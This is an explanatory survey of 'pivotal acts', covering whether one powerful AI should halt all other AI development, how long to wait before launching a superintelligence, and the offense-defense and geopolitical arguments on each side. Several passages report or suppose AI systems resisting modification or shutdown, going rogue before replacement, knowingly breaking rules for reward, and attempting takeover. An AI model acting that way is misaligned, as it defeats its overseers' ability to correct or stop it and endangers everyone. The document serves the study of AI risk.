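# Pivotal acts by a superintelligence, and how long to wait before calling alignment solved

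## What is a pivotal act, and what scenario is at issue?

In discussions of AI risk, a pivotal act is an action, usually taken using a powerful AI, that greatly and lastingly raises the chance of a good long-run future. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The act people most often have in mind is stopping all other AI projects.

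One plan built around a pivotal act has three steps. First, an AI that its makers trust halts all other AI development. Then the world waits. Finally, people start a more powerful or less restricted system, but only once they are very confident that it is aligned. After the halt, nobody needs to hurry for fear that a rival will finish first, so the remaining question is how long to wait. While the world waits, people keep dying of things a superintelligence might cure, and other disasters may strike. But if a mistake at the end would be irreversible, is it rational to wait for near certainty?

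A superintelligence here is an AI that far surpasses humans in all or nearly all cognitive abilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal from MIRI's governance researchers, points out that many AI companies openly aim to build AIs that outdo people at every cognitive task. An AI is aligned if it pursues what its makers intend, even when it could get away with pursuing something else. A limited AI carries out only a bounded task. The launch is the irreversible step of letting a superintelligence act freely or building a successor that nobody can stop.

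*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains why those who expect an uncontrolled superintelligence to end human life think nobody could undo its launch. An AI with the wrong goals has a reason to keep them, because a modified version of it would act against what it now values, and a superintelligence would have the means to prevent the modification. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky grants that human science could solve alignment given a hundred years and unlimited retries. He worries that the solution has to work on the "first critical try". A halt might provide the hundred years, but it could not make a failed launch retryable.

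### Yudkowsky's definition

Yudkowsky wrote up the term in 2015 on Arbital, a website that hosted his explanations of alignment theory. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Yudkowsky calls the term "guarded", meaning that people should refuse to broaden its definition, because some have incentives to stretch it. For example, someone with a grant for "AI safety" may prefer to write about truck drivers who lose their jobs to robots, because they can be sure of finishing that paper. They can then argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries race each other to build AI. Yudkowsky objects that even if every link held, the paper would be only one small input among many.

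Yudkowsky applies the same test to work much more closely related to alignment. An AI so tightly confined that it could only output machine-checkable proofs of theorems people chose beforehand would not count as pivotal, because nobody has yet named a theorem whose proof would make the world safer from the next AI project. Such an AI would still advance mathematics, which bears on alignment, and he allows that someone may find a clever use for it. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis are not pivotal either. A unified world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

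Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with a deck of cards that contains a few aces. Red aces stand for good superintelligences and black aces for disastrous ones. The deal goes on until an ace turns up or some other card stops it. Chess programs and voice assistants are ordinary cards, and drawing any number of them leaves the aces in the deck. A card that slows the deal by 1% is not pivotal, and neither is one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, although the second would be highly desirable. A card that changes the aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. A joker that keeps any ace from ever appearing would be momentous but not necessarily good, since it would keep out the red aces too. In these terms, the three-step plan is to pause the deal, improve and inspect the deck during the pause, and then draw on purpose.

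A pivotal act can turn a probably bad outcome into a probably good one without guaranteeing it. Suppose the operators of a limited AI have barred it from modelling human minds in any detail, but it can build molecular machines. They tell it to make a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. They then upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal, so that each calendar day gives them about 27 years of thought. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, so the upload alone doesn't determine whether the world is saved or destroyed. But they no longer have to race everybody else at the same speed, and they have time to check their work. Unlike the theorem-prover, which adds a little to a body of mathematics that is growing anyway, this AI produces the only uploads there are.

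However, the acceleration applies only to thinking. The uploads would wait 27 subjective years for an experiment that takes a day in the laboratory, so the example is strongest if alignment is mainly a theoretical problem.

### How the meaning moved

Until November 2021, "pivotal" also applied to disasters. The older definition covered any event that would make a large difference a billion years later, and its examples included an unaligned AI taking over the universe. The question of how hard pivotal acts tend to be needed two answers, because destroying the world looks much easier than saving it, so Yudkowsky agreed to change the definition. On the revised Arbital page, "pivotal act" means only good actions that "upset the current gameboard", the bad counterparts are called existential catastrophes, and "astronomically significant event" covers both.

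The term then spread well beyond MIRI, and many people now use it to mean only its best-known example, shutting down all other AI projects. Thomas Cederborg used it in roughly that way in *A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time*, an essay about proposals for an AI that frees its designers from time pressure "so that they can take their time while designing another AI". One reader objected that an act that fails to buy ample time is not a pivotal act. Another replied that Yudkowsky counts the fifty uploads as pivotal even though they may not succeed, but Cederborg changed the title anyway.

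A pivotal act in Yudkowsky's sense need not shut down rival projects, and a shutdown alone is not enough to qualify. The uploads in his example outpace rival projects without stopping any of them. A six-year halt changes the distant future only if somebody has a plan that succeeds within six years. Otherwise the same race resumes later, perhaps with better hardware. Whether a halt is a pivotal act therefore depends on what people do during it, which they may not know when they order it.

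### From one step to three

Ben Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) combined the halt, the wait and the launch before Yudkowsky had written up the term "pivotal act". It proposed an AI about as far above humans in general intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. The AI would prevent anyone from developing technology that threatened its work, and it would hand the world over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought building such a nanny would be a very large but feasible engineering project. He thought nobody had any idea how to build an AI that keeps a friendly set of goals while it rewrites itself into something massively smarter, and he hoped the nanny would give people time to find out.

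Goertzel says the 200-year figure is somewhat arbitrary. The deadline is also an important difference between his plan and the three-step scenario, because it ends the wait whether or not anyone has become confident. A journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allows for a nanny that holds off superhuman AI forever.

In those years, MIRI had a one-step plan, which was to work out how to give an AI good values, build it, and let it act on its own judgement. By the mid-2010s, the institute had moved closer to Goertzel's order of events. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. It argued that nobody could yet say with confidence what such a future looks like, so humanity needed a stable period in which to find out and to solve alignment for fully autonomous systems. That would require ending what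 MIRI calls the acute risk period, the time in which somebody might cause an existential catastrophe with AI. MIRI expected that developers would need a "minimal aligned AGI" to end this period. Such a system could automate a small set of science and engineering tasks. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with a human-like range of abilities.) MIRI expected catastrophe if people instead made irreversible decisions about the distant future under strong time pressure.

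*Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explained that the minimum in the phrase applies to capabilities, because each additional capability is one more thing to align and one more way to fail. Some readers had taken the phrase to mean a minimally aligned AGI, with as little safety work as one could get away with. The post also explained that the list described the course of events that would surprise MIRI least if things turned out well, not MIRI's own programme of work.

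MIRI has since given up on using AI to bring about the halt, but it still proposes to halt, wait and then launch. Its leading answer in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* was worldwide coordination to prevent the creation of powerful AGI. Its leaders wanted people with enhanced minds, possibly uploads, to work out alignment afterwards.

### A limited AI or a full superintelligence

The original search was for the least capable AI that could perform a pivotal act. Arbital notes that a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is perfectly safe but useless. The difficulty is finding an act that is big enough to matter but narrow enough that an AI that can do little else is far safer to build. Even a limited AI that can design brain scanners or molecular machines is well beyond any human engineer in those fields.

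Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons to expect that such a system would be easier to make safe than a "sovereign", Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own judgement. A task-directed system can ask its operators questions before and during a task, and its makers can limit its powers to what the task needs. A task also comes to an end, and describing one safely should be simpler than describing everything that people value. Even so, the page describes the expected improvement as only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Yudkowsky (2017) explains part of the difficulty in *Limited AGI*. A general intelligence has no separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its makers can't simply make it good at one and bad at the other. More power also helps with almost any task, so the incentive to acquire it appears throughout the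 system.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that the restriction helps much. In the discussion attached to the Arbital page, he argued that an AI that needs a human decision at every step would soon become impractical. He proposed a variant that mostly predicts what its operator would say and asks only occasionally. He thought such an AI should fail catastrophically only if its predictions were wrong or the original design would also have failed, and that an AI doesn't need a subtle grasp of human values to predict that its operator won't order the operator's own death. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano was assuming a solution to the central problem, which is to find a design that does nothing lethal unless it makes a factual error. He claimed only a little over a one-half probability that a sovereign is much harder to build than a limited AI, and MIRI's whole order of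 work depends on that judgement.

If a full superintelligence carries out the halt, far more has to be in place beforehand. The makers of a limited AI must know how to get one bounded job done without side effects, and they can leave the rest of alignment for the waiting period. The makers of a superintelligence that can overpower every AI project on Earth must already trust it not to misuse that ability. If they are wrong, the irreversible error happens at the halt, and waiting cannot repair it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% at the halt and another 10% at a launch that follows immediately. The combined risk is 19%. A wait that cuts the launch risk to 0.1% lowers the total to about 10.1%, but further waiting cannot bring it below 10%.

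Makers who trust a superintelligence to obey an order to stop other projects could still have good reasons to wait before letting it govern unsupervised. They may not yet trust it to do that, or they may not have settled whose wishes the launched system should serve. They may also want stronger proof once they have no rivals. A 90% chance of success can look acceptable when a less careful rival is about to launch, but reckless when the alternative is another year of study.

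### Who does the waiting

If the AI is limited, its operators do the waiting. They decide when to launch, and they keep a tool that nobody else has. Arbital calls this an ongoing moral hazard because the temptation to use the tool for something else lasts as long as they have it. A superintelligence could instead do the waiting itself and judge when a successor is safe, but then everyone would depend on the judgement of a system whose reliability is in doubt. Uploaded researchers would shorten the wait for everyone else more than anything else could, because they would think faster. If fifty of them need a thousand years of thought, the rest of the world waits about five weeks.

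In another scenario, the public waits and decides whether superintelligence should be built. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of AI and legal personality, reports that about 68,000 people had signed the Statement on Superintelligence in late 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports doing so. Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of MIRI's early plan, applies the same standard to small groups in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. He argues that no small team could ever have been justifiably confident enough to press the launch button. In his view, the plan was pointless for a careful team, which would never have pressed it, and any team that pressed it anyway would have been gambling with everyone else's lives without their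 consent.

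## Why would anyone want one AI to stop all the others?

The usual case for a halt runs as follows:

1. An unaligned superintelligence could kill everyone.
2. Making one project safe does not make the others safe.
3. If the others continue, one of them will eventually build an unaligned superintelligence.
4. So someone must stop them.

The conclusion follows only if nobody could contain an unaligned superintelligence once it existed. If aligned AIs could reliably defeat it, the other projects could carry on and the world could deal with their failures. Much of the disagreement about pivotal acts is about this assumption. The conclusion also doesn't establish who would stop the other projects. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who criticises the whole idea of pivotal acts in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, objects that it need not be the team with the first safe AI.

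### The danger from a single failure

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. It explains part of the reasoning with the chess program Stockfish, which never goes easy on an opponent and finds another plan when something blocks its first. MIRI argues that any AI able to finish long projects in a surprising world needs the same persistence. If such an AI has the wrong goal, people who try to correct it or switch it off are obstacles to work around.

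Others give lower numbers. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI scientists, who said he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and another time put the risk above 50%. But the premise only says that an unaligned superintelligence *could* kill everyone, so people can accept it without sharing MIRI's pessimism, as Paul Christiano largely does. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he grants that humanity would have very little chance of keeping control of its future if extremely powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm somewhere. He also thinks nobody knows how hard alignment is, because society has put so little work into it. That is a reason to doubt estimates of how often projects will fail, but not a reason to think a failure would be less dangerous.

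### Why one safe project is not enough

One company's aligned AI does not by itself affect its competitors' training runs. The competitors may not know how the company aligned it, or may not want to pay for the extra work. Even if alignment added only 10% to the cost of a project, a developer that feared losing a race might skip it.

Yudkowsky set out this problem in September 2021, in written conversations with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful about alignment. In what Yudkowsky considers the best case, only a few actors have AGI for somewhere between three months and two years, and all of them choose not to scale it up to the point where it destroys the world. After that, too many people have code that will do so "if its intelligence dial is turned up", by which he roughly means running the same program with far more computation. The first developers' restraint lasts only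 as long as their lead, so somebody has to use that time to "flip the gameboard". He thought this would require an AGI, because if people could do it without one, they could do it already, and he knew of no such act.

A safe project could protect everybody else without anyone shutting down the other projects if it found an alignment method that cost almost nothing, nearly every developer adopted it, and regulators caught the few who didn't. On Yudkowsky's broad definition, spreading the method might itself count as a pivotal act. The dispute is then about whether anyone will find a method that cheap and reliable before the safe project loses its lead.

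### Twenty projects

The claim that somebody will eventually fail gets its force from repetition. Suppose 20 independent projects each carry a 5% chance of catastrophe. The chance that all of them avoid it is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Every one of the 20 developers could truthfully say that its own project was 95% safe. The result is very sensitive to the assumptions, however:

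| Assumption | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 20 independent projects, 5% each | 64% |
| 100 independent projects, 5% each | 99.4% |
| 20 independent projects, 1% each | 18% |
| 20 independent projects, 0.1% each | 2% |
| 20 projects, a 4% chance of a fatal flaw in all of them, otherwise 1% each | 21% |
| 20 projects, a 5% chance of a fatal flaw in all of them, otherwise no risk | 5% |

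If safety methods spread and cut the risk per project from 5% to 0.1%, 20 projects together are less dangerous than one was before. If each new project is instead half as risky as the one before, starting from 5%, the total risk never reaches 10%, however many projects follow. But if the risk falls more slowly, with the second project carrying 5% divided by two, the third 5% divided by three, and so on, catastrophe is certain in the long run, though the chance passes 50% only after more than half a million projects. Anyone who claims that catastrophe will "eventually" happen therefore needs a reason to think the risk per project will stop falling. A steady supply of careless newcomers would be one, since cheaper hardware and published methods let in people who could not have competed earlier.

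If failures are correlated, the chance that any project fails is lower, as the bottom rows of the table show, but a failure is much worse. If 20 projects share one fatal flaw, there are 20 unaligned superintelligences and no aligned ones to oppose them. If failures are independent, at least one is more likely, but most of the other projects can still respond. Anyone who expects aligned AIs to protect the world should therefore prefer a mixture of designs, even though it raises the chance that one of them fails.

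### Ngo's doubts

Ngo told Yudkowsky that the "pivotal act" framing "builds in doom by default", because it starts from the premise that the world ends unless someone intervenes. He was also unsure how governments would behave and how much time would separate roughly human-level AI from AI that threatens human existence.

Ngo's main alternative was to have AI help solve alignment before it became dangerous. Human brains evolved in a harsh environment where seeking power over others was an advantage, while developers can train a neural network on mathematics or science. He therefore expected AIs to become strongly superhuman at understanding the world before they became strongly superhuman at pursuing goals in it. He pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do some reasoning but became incoherent when it ran for long.

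Yudkowsky replied, as he had argued in *Limited AGI*, that such abilities are hard to separate. He expected that an AI that could solve hard scientific problems would be close to being able to take over the world, even if no one had trained it to. GPT-3's incoherence has proved weak support for Ngo's side, because developers want AIs that can work for long periods and train them to do so. By 2025 MIRI could point to OpenAI's o1, which planned further ahead and acted more tenaciously than earlier language models. But these systems have not taken over the world, and Ngo only needed the gap between the two abilities to last long enough for AIs to do useful alignment research.

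Ngo also suggested two milder pivotal acts. AI might help monitor every project closely enough that the United States and China could cooperate without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Or it might produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs that scared world leaders into restricting progress.

Yudkowsky thought countries would never agree to monitoring strict enough to prevent disaster once the know-how had spread. He equated sufficiently compelling arguments with superhuman manipulation, which he called about the worst domain for trying to align an AI. That seems too quick, because a laboratory could publish an experiment in which an AI deceives its developers, and other laboratories could repeat it without having to trust the AI that designed it. Christiano includes convincing demonstrations of this sort among the ways aligned AIs could lower the risk, though leaders might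 not act on them.

### Obedient AIs with rival owners

A halt might be necessary even if every developer solved alignment, because an AI that obeys its owner will also obey an order to attack. The people in charge of AI projects will probably want systems that obey them rather than systems that serve humanity as a whole. Obedience may also be easier to achieve, and it lets developers correct their mistakes.

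Suppose several owners have such AIs and no AI stops the others. Each AI can help improve itself, so sooner or later an owner may tell one to hide, build self-copying factories, develop new weapons and strike before anyone else does. The factories could be underground or, if necessary, far from Earth. If whoever strikes first wins, each new owner is one more person who might give that order, which gives the others more reason to give it sooner.

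A careful owner may put off disarming the others even if it could defeat them, because the attack could be bloody. Without some overwhelming new technology, a halt might require sabotaging rival data centres and then watching the whole world, at the risk of nuclear war. A ruthless owner may be willing to attack anyway. The objection that a careful owner could strike first if the first to strike can defeat everybody, and that a ruthless owner can't win if nobody can, overlooks this difference in willingness.

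If every AI owner would rather have a lasting peace than a war it might win, the danger comes from the fear that someone else will attack first, and inspections could reduce that fear. The situation would then not be the one-time prisoner's dilemma that some people describe, because in a prisoner's dilemma attacking is the better choice whatever the others do.

The number of owners also matters. Suppose each controls an equal share of the world's resources, and an attacker ends up with everything or nothing. If there are two owners, one that cares only about its expected share gains from attacking when its chance of success is above 50%. If there are ten, any chance above 10% is enough. Most people who had a tenth of an enormously rich world would not accept a 90% chance of losing it to get the rest. But a single owner who would accept those odds could start a war, and so could one who wrongly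 believed another was about to attack.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that unaligned AIs could cause a similar disaster. He was especially worried about attacks that come before people have had time to strengthen their networks and institutions, such as an out-of-control AI starting a full nuclear exchange with existing weapons.

### Can the defenders win?

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, rejects the assumption that one unaligned superintelligence would be enough to destroy humanity. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), he argues that the damage an AI can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. A country with North Korea's estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today North Korea is a poor and isolated state because others are much stronger. Barak imagines measuring intelligence roughly by computing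 power, which is divided among attackers, defenders and ordinary business. He thinks defenders can keep something like the present balance as long as they have far more of it than attackers, because better AI makes both sides more effective.

He adds that the difficulty of an attack may rise faster than the damage it does. Killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones, and killing everyone would be extremely hard. Barak therefore doesn't accept the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" that civilisation will be devastated by default at some level of technology. He expects the more numerous aligned AIs to discover dangerous technologies first and give people time to prepare.

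Barak still agrees that humanity would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy us. In a reply to critics, he says that the defenders' advantage should resemble the United States' advantage over North Korea, not its rough nuclear parity with Russia. He also wants developers to commit a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power to safety.

One critic in the discussion of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* expects superintelligence to compress a century of technological progress into about five years. Defenders would then have to stop every lethal invention that appeared, perhaps including engineered bacteria and tiny self-copying machines. With ten such inventions and a 90% chance of handling each, their chance of handling all ten would be only about 35%. Barak objected that this seemed to assume an infinite advantage for the attacker. The critic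 replied that a finite advantage would be enough, and gave the example of deflecting an asteroid, which is possible in principle but which people in 1825 could not have managed within a few years, however hard they tried.

Barak and Christiano draw opposite lessons from COVID-19. Barak thinks the pandemic showed that governments can mobilise quickly and impose harsh restrictions, which Bostrom had assumed they mostly could not do. In 2019, Christiano put the odds that humanity would rise to the challenge of a novel, high-stakes problem at about even, and the pandemic lowered his confidence. Both readings fit what happened, because governments acted forcefully but mostly after the virus had spread. Acting that late would not help against a weapon that killed everyone at once.

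Christiano nevertheless calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided". He thinks aligned AIs can shorten the dangerous period through many contributions, none of which has to be decisive. They can speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger of unaligned systems and use up "free energy", his term for the easy opportunities an unaligned AI could exploit to grow explosively. For example, an unaligned AI would find it harder to raise money or break into computers if aligned AIs had already taken the profitable trades and patched the software. He also expects that before any AI can overpower humanity with molecular machines, slightly weaker AIs will have transformed ordinary research, or else killed people in a less exotic way. He thinks Yudkowsky's picture of a single powerful system facing an otherwise unchanged world is very unlikely.

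Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a related point in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), his reply to a forecast of rapid AI takeover. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors in our buildings by then. He also imagines tiny filters inside the body and a system that adjusts people's immune systems as soon as someone discovers a new pathogen. His argument is a good corrective to scenarios in which technology speeds up only for the attacker. But the defender, unlike an attacker who ignores the law, needs permission to enter the buildings. The filters must also be in place before the attacker chooses to strike.

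Some people who favour a halt think that attackers have a physical advantage, because releasing a great deal of energy in one place is much easier than building something that can withstand it. No city wall can survive a direct nuclear hit, for example. But nuclear states have managed without such walls by hiding and spreading out their weapons so that enough will survive to retaliate. AIs could similarly keep hidden copies of themselves.

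Retaliation only deters attackers who have something to lose. Governments can't move their populations out of range, but an AI with no attachment to Earth could send copies of itself into space before it attacked. An AI that expects its developers to delete it may have even less reason to hold back. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) argues that such an AI might reasonably attempt a takeover that would probably fail. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that a model due for replacement within months may have to go rogue as soon as it has any chance. Early attempts by weak AIs could help the defenders, because they would probably fail and would warn everyone else.

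Deterrence between states is more promising, but it requires them to know how far their rivals have got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains that major powers have a strong incentive to find out, since a rival's lead could threaten their own power. If they misjudge it, they may attack a project that was years from success or overlook one that was nearly finished. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI will fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive capabilities available to more people. If it mainly makes them more available, deterrence will be less useful, because small groups are harder to find and threaten than states.

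### What would settle the dispute

Eli Tyre's *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* describes two AIs fighting with drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other with 150. One of the facts that matter most is how many extra drones the less intelligent AI needs to make up the difference. If a few more are enough, the many ordinary AIs and governments that own most of the world's factories can defeat a smarter newcomer. If no realistic number is enough, a small lead in intelligence could beat everyone, and the case for stopping other projects in advance becomes much stronger.

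In experiments with the board game Hex, AI players needed about twice their opponent's computing power to win two thirds of their games. This gives a little support to Barak's view, since it suggests that advantages grow steadily rather than explosively. But Hex players start on equal terms, and neither can destroy the other's computer before the game begins.

It also matters whether the defenders can recover from a defeat. Suppose they win 99% of their contests with unaligned AIs. If a loss means a ruined power grid, they can rebuild it. If a single loss kills everyone, 100 independent attacks give the attackers a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Barak's comparison with crime and terrorism fits the recoverable case, because societies survive many successful crimes. An engineered pandemic or self-copying machines may leave no survivors.

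The defenders' head start could change these odds. An aligned AI that discovers a new pathogen a year before anyone can make it may have time to develop a vaccine, but people still have to manufacture and distribute it. Defenders have to protect billions of people in less time than one attacker needs to build a weapon. Buterin is right that AI could speed up both, but people may not accept filters, vaccines and inspections any faster.

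Finally, the defenders have to be on our side. In the discussion of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, one commenter argued that if developers fail to align their AIs, the AIs will tend to be unaligned for the same reason. Another replied that AIs from the same company will resemble each other, but those from different companies will have quite different values. If the reply is right, an unaligned AI will probably face opponents that don't share its flaw. But if most companies use the same flawed training methods, building more AIs to guard the world could mostly add more attackers.

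## Could an AI stop everyone else and keep them stopped?

To halt all other AI development, an AI and its operators would need a large enough lead to act before anyone could stop them. They would also need to act in every country, including those with nuclear weapons, find hidden projects, and keep this up for as long as the world waited. If they had an independent 80% chance of managing each of these four things, they would have only about a 41% chance of managing them all. The chances aren't independent, because an AI far ahead of everyone would find all four easier, but it would also be harder to trust.

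### Why a weak AI would not be enough

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) makes this problem central. He argues that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning tasks that an AI too weak to be dangerous could do, but that would still keep every other project from destroying the world a year later. A later edition from MIRI makes the same claim but uses the phrase "pivotal weak use".

Yudkowsky told Ngo that if people could stop all other AI projects without an AI, they could do it already. He argues that they can't, because the people running those projects would resist and are about as capable as anyone who might try to stop them. The AI would therefore have to do something its makers could not have worked out. Yudkowsky's usual example is destroying all GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI systems. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it as a slight overestimate of the power needed to stop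 the other projects. An AI that could destroy all GPUs could probably also build molecular machines, which would make it dangerous whatever its orders were.

Yudkowsky compares an AI that could carry out a halt to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its safety features work. Developers usually let an AI fail many times in training, but they couldn't let it make a thousand failed attempts at a halt such as destroying all GPUs, because other people would notice. The AI would have to learn from safe tasks and then behave well on a dangerous one. Even present systems don't reliably stay within bounds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points to AIs that knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and cites investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

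This makes the three-step plan look circular. The halt is supposed to give people time to solve alignment, but they have to solve much of it before they can order the halt. The plan can work only if the halt needs much less alignment than the launch. Yudkowsky thinks it does, and he would accept an AI that performed the act with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. In his view, almost all the difficulty is in getting from near-certain extinction to any real chance of survival, and reducing the risk to 5% would then take only slightly more effort.

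Whether anyone else should accept such odds depends on the risk they expect without a halt. Suppose the halt has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the wait that follows cuts the risk at launch to 5%. The total risk is 52.5%. That is a big improvement for someone who expects a 90% chance of extinction otherwise, but more than five times worse for someone who expects 10%. Even if the halt carried only a 5% risk, the total would be about 9.8%, so the second person would gain almost nothing.

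The weakest step in Yudkowsky's argument is the claim that people could already do anything a safe AI could help them do. Some tasks are within human ability but cost too much. Checking the records of every large data centre might take more inspectors than governments could hire, while thousands of copies of an ordinary AI could do it cheaply. But the AIs could check only the records that governments let them see. The argument is therefore strongest for a halt that one group imposes on everybody else.

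In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) oppose any national attempt to take control of AI, but they suggest that such a project might be safer if it aimed at one strategic capability instead of building a superintelligence and then deciding what to do with it. For example, AIs that could replace ordinary workers might give their owner a huge economic advantage without being much smarter than people. The owner might then use this wealth to gain lasting control. But getting rich takes time, and rivals could build the same kind of AI in the meantime.

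### How large a lead?

Bostrom calls a sufficient lead a decisive strategic advantage. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) reports that he means technological and other advantages great enough to allow complete world domination. Whoever used such an advantage could create what he calls a singleton, a world with a single decision-maker at the top. That decision-maker could be an AI, a government or a group of people who command an AI.

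An AI that only stopped other AI projects would leave everything else to existing governments. It might still need a decisive advantage to stop them, because a government with nuclear weapons could threaten war if anyone interfered with its data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of dominance. At the lower level, a state can overpower its rivals in most ways, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure, but they can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. At the higher level, which the paper calls a strategic monopoly, the rivals can't retaliate at all. An AI would need the higher level to reliably stop projects that a nuclear power wanted to continue.

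The best reason to think a lead of a few months could be enough is that AI may soon do AI research by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that if this made progress ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Suppose a company reaches this point six months before its nearest rival. By the time the rival gets there, the company has made what used to be five years of progress, and its AI is much further ahead than it was at the start.

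Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that this would be a decisive advantage. They imagine numbering AI systems by capability. A state with a level-30 system might dominate one with a level-15 system, but it doesn't follow that it would dominate one with a level-29 system. If each improvement takes more computing power and data than the last, catching up is also easier than pulling ahead, especially since a rival can train its own model on the leader's outputs.

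A rival could also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a scale where level 5 means a company can withstand the most determined attacks by the best-equipped states. They think the higher levels would take much longer than a few months to reach. A theft could wipe out five years of progress in a day if the thief had enough chips and skill to use the model. AI might help companies protect themselves, but it would also help the attackers.

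The leader might also be unable or unwilling to use its lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention the view that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. Six months of very fast research might produce excellent designs, but factories would still need time to build the weapons. Barnett and Scher list other ways to fail. A superintelligence might not be able to prevent nuclear retaliation, or its owners might decide not to use it because they feared abuses of power.

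Takahashi gives a more theoretical reason for doubt. To be sure of dominating its opponents, an AI must predict their moves and have an answer to each one. The difficulty of many prediction problems grows exponentially with their size. For example, if looking one move further ahead multiplies the possibilities by ten, an AI with ten times the computing power sees only one move further. An AI might therefore need an overwhelming advantage in computing power. But Takahashi allows that, with luck, an AI could make a temporary lead permanent by using it to gain more resources before the others caught up.

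Finally, the company or government has to stay in control of the AI that gives it the lead. The faster the AI improves, the less time people have to check it. The tenfold acceleration could make a six-month lead decisive, but it is also a reason to expect that nobody would control the resulting AI.

### Where the race stands

As of late 2026, no project is publicly known to have a large enough lead. Several American companies have models of roughly equal strength, and the best Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, are only months behind. A company that wanted to stop everyone else would have to start with competitors in its own country, and its government could stop it first. The government could instead merge the companies into a national project, which Barnett and Scher think might extend the American lead. But that would give China more reason to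 fear that the United States was trying to dominate it.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, doubt that the United States and China are already racing to superintelligence. They see much less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. The United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, even allowing some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. In public, China doesn't obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. This evidence would not reveal a secret project. Rendall and colleagues also worry that talk of a race could start a race, and they quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

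### What rivals would do first

Other states may sabotage a project meant to stop everyone else before it is ready. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to do this to any project that comes close to dominance. A rival would see the project as a threat whether its makers lost control of the AI or kept it. The makers' good intentions don't change this, since the rival can't verify them and would be at the makers' mercy.

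The three authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would begin with spying and covert sabotage, and could escalate to open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missile strikes. If every state expects this, none will try for a monopoly, and superintelligence will arrive later even without a treaty. The authors think the major powers are already in this situation. They particularly criticize proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, because China could watch the site by satellite and would act before the project finished.

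Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, reaches a darker conclusion. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, sees four ways for a race to end:

- an agreement or outside force stops it;
- one side builds AGI and uses it, or some other means, to stop the others;
- the racers destroy each other's ability to continue;
- several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time.

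The second ending is the pivotal act, and Aguirre doubts that it can be brought about peacefully. In his view, military superiority means war, cyberattacks would lead to war, and the idea of an AI so persuasive that everyone else gives up is "magical thinking". He expects other powers to try to steal or destroy the AI before it is finished, and thinks their attacks would end only when everyone had lost either the ability to race or the ability to attack. He overlooks the possibility of a standoff. Nuclear powers have lived for decades with rivals they could attack, because each expects to lose more from a war than from leaving the other alone.

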